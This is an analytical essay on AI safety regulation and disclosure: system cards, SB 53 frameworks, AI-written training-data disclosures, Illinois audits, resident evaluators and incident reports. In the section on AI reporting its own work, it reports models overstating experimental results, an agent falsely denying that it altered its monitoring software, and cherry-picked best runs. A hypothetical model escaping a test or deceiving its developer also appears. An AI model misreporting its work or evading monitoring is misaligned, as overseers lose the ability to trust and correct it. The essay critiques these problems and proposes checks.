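It is much harder for outsiders to judge whether developers follow their frameworks. According to *Mythos Co-evaluated Opus 4.7*, Anthropic rated Mythos Preview a low catastrophic risk in every category under its framework, but withheld it from general release because it no longer trusted its tests to judge so capable a model. Ars Technica reports that the company was concerned about the model's skill at finding security flaws. Under either explanation, Anthropic was stricter than its framework required. The public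 knows about this decision because the model was not on sale. If a developer skipped a test it had promised in its framework, outsiders would probably not find out.

### What a safety document earns

Doctors could sometimes bill for a higher visit level by recording one more finding. Developers are not paid more for writing a 245-page system card, and the state laws would accept a much shorter report, so it is unclear who the additional pages are for.

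Legal compliance explains little of these documents' length. Anthropic's card had reached 120 pages by May 2025, four months before California enacted SB 53. A company worried mainly about lawsuits would also publish less, since the state laws prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

Lawyers have more influence on the frameworks. Anthropic has a compliance framework for SB 53 and other regulations, and a separate voluntary safety policy that may go further. Because the state can fine a developer for breaking its legal framework, a developer has a reason to put cautious promises there and ambitious ones in the voluntary document. This may not protect the developer, because California's definition of a framework, "documented technical and organizational protocols" for catastrophic risk, could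 cover both documents. A court would have to decide. There is no sign yet that the law has led developers to promise less. In Zhu's sample, weakening changes made up 78% of the total before SB 53 took effect and 72% afterwards.

Splitting the documents also makes the legal one harder to follow. Anthropic's compliance framework went through four versions between December 2025 and July 2026. Its changelog describes them, but Zhu found that the company had withdrawn the first three versions, so readers cannot check the changelog against them.

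The press and the public clearly read the cards. Ars Technica's headline on the 244-page Mythos Preview card was about the 20 hours of psychiatry that Anthropic gave the model, and Willison recommended the Claude 4 card to fans of hard science fiction. A strange and vivid section can bring a company attention whether or not it helps anyone assess a risk. The Mythos Preview card opens by calling the model Anthropic's most capable to date, which would also suit customers and investors.

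The best evidence that the cards also serve safety is that they include information that makes the company look worse. In the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk posed by a misaligned model from very low to low because of incidents in cybersecurity tests. A sales brochure would have left this out, but including it doesn't prove that the motive was safety, since candour can improve a company's reputation.

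Unlike a doctor under the old billing rules, a developer has more to gain from a flattering headline and order of results than from adding pages. Length still matters, because most readers of a 319-page report will see only the headlines. A regulator could counter this by requiring developers to put their worst safety results, and any that have become worse since the last model, on the first page.

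### When AI systems write about AI work

Developers can now have a model write their disclosures. In *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?*, Johnston examined a document that Anthropic published under a different California law, AB 2013, which requires companies to describe their training data. An AI detector classified the entire text as AI-generated. Detectors can be wrong, but Johnston also asked Claude to write a vague disclosure for an invented company, and some of its phrases were nearly identical to Anthropic's.

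Meta's disclosure gave few facts. It described the data as "billions of tokens" (a token is a word or part of one), although Meta had trained a 2024 model on 15 trillion. It did not specifically mention the pirated books that had come to light in a lawsuit. Johnston could check the disclosure only because such outside sources existed. The disclosures from OpenAI and xAI seemed to be written by people and were similarly vague, so AI drafting doesn't explain the vagueness, though it does make vague text quicker to produce. Anthropic's disclosure was the longest and, in Johnston's view, perhaps the best.

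rentierdigital reports that Anthropic also had a model, Mythos Preview, review the Opus 4.8 system card with access to the company's internal messages. The messages gave the reviewer something to check the draft against, which a doctor reviewing an AI-drafted note in the evening often lacks. A model can read thousands of messages and notice that engineers discussed a problem the card leaves out. But Anthropic trained the reviewer and decided what to publish, so outsiders have to trust the company about both the review and the card.

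More serious problems arise when an AI system reports on its own work. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Epoch AI (2026) asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, one model achieved 15% of the human method's gain and the other 2%, and the models' write-ups overstated the results. In the same month, OpenAI reported that an AI agent had falsely denied changing the software that monitored it.

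A report can overstate a result even if every sentence in it is true. Suppose an agent tries 40 variants of a training method, none of them better than the old one, and chance typically moves each score by 1% between runs. The best of the 40 will probably beat the old method's average by about 2%. If the agent writes that variant 23 improved the score by 2%, it describes that run accurately, but an engineer who reads only the report will adopt a method that is no better than the old one.

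A log would expose this if the training software recorded every run and the agent could not edit the entries. The engineer would see the other 39 attempts, and repeating variant 23 a few times would make the gain disappear. Human researchers also report only their best run, but an agent can write dozens of reports in a day, so people will have time to check only a few. If a developer's safety case rests on experiments that agents ran, the logs and a few repeated runs are better evidence than the write-ups.

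### Audits, resident evaluators and incident reports

The Illinois governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, making the state the first to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift from self-reported compliance to independent verification. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that advocates had also wanted audits in the earlier state laws but failed to keep them in.

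The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large developer, from 2028, to hire an auditor every year to check whether it has complied with the publication rules and its own framework. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and payment may not depend on the result. The auditor can see all material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted documents. The auditor's report must describe any material failures to comply, assess the company's internal controls and explain the method. The developer then has 30 days to publish the report, with redactions.

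These terms are stronger than the ones for certifying health records software, but they have several weaknesses:

- **Choice of auditor.** The developer chooses and pays. It cannot reduce the fee because of a bad report, but it can hire someone else next year, and eClinicalWorks had the leader of its overseer's team replaced after critical reports.
- **Access.** The developer may restrict note-taking and copying and require the auditor to read everything on its premises. The state has a right only to a redacted report.
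- **Scope.** The auditor measures the developer against the developer's own promises, so a vague framework is easy to pass. Incident reporting is in a separate part of the law that the audit need not cover.
- **Changing rules.** Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary document, went through five versions between February and July 2026. If its legal framework changes as often, an auditor will have to find out which promises applied on the day of each decision.

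Expertise is also scarce. MultiState estimates that there is roughly a year and a half before the first audits to train auditors and build auditing organisations.

Resident evaluators would work inside the company all year. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress that would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also called for evaluators inside the labs in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). These evaluators could read raw results, ask why engineers stopped a test, and learn about doubts that nobody would put in a report, without engineers having to write anything extra.

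However, an evaluator who depends on the company's staff for information, and may hope to work there, has reasons not to annoy them. Governments would have to recruit people whom AI companies can pay far more. A team of five could follow only a small part of the work in a company with thousands of staff and agents running experiments overnight. Every evaluator is also one more person who could leak the model or be hacked. If something went wrong, the developer could point out that government evaluators had been on site. The public would learn little unless the evaluators published their findings, which would bring back much of the paperwork.

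Incident reports are the shortest of these records. California's form must cover the date, why the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the developer was using the model internally. A developer gains nothing by padding the report, and the law requires a state office to read it. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of discovering it in New York and Illinois, and within 15 days in California. If lives are in imminent danger, all three states require the developer to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

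The developer decides whether an event qualifies as a reportable incident, and the definition is narrow. If a model broke out of a test and entered another company's computers, this would not count as loss of control unless somebody died or was hurt. It might still qualify if the developer judged that the model had deceived it in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. Employees can report what the company doesn't. Illinois protects safety staff who tell the state about violations and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Unlike the False Claims Act, Illinois law doesn't offer whistleblowers a share of any penalty.

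The reports are also confidential. The states will publish yearly summaries without names, but the laws cover so few companies that officials may have to leave out much of the detail to keep the companies anonymous. Because the deadlines are short, developers will often write their reports before they understand what happened. The laws allow but don't require a developer to file an amended report when it learns more, so an early guess about the cause could remain in the state's files.
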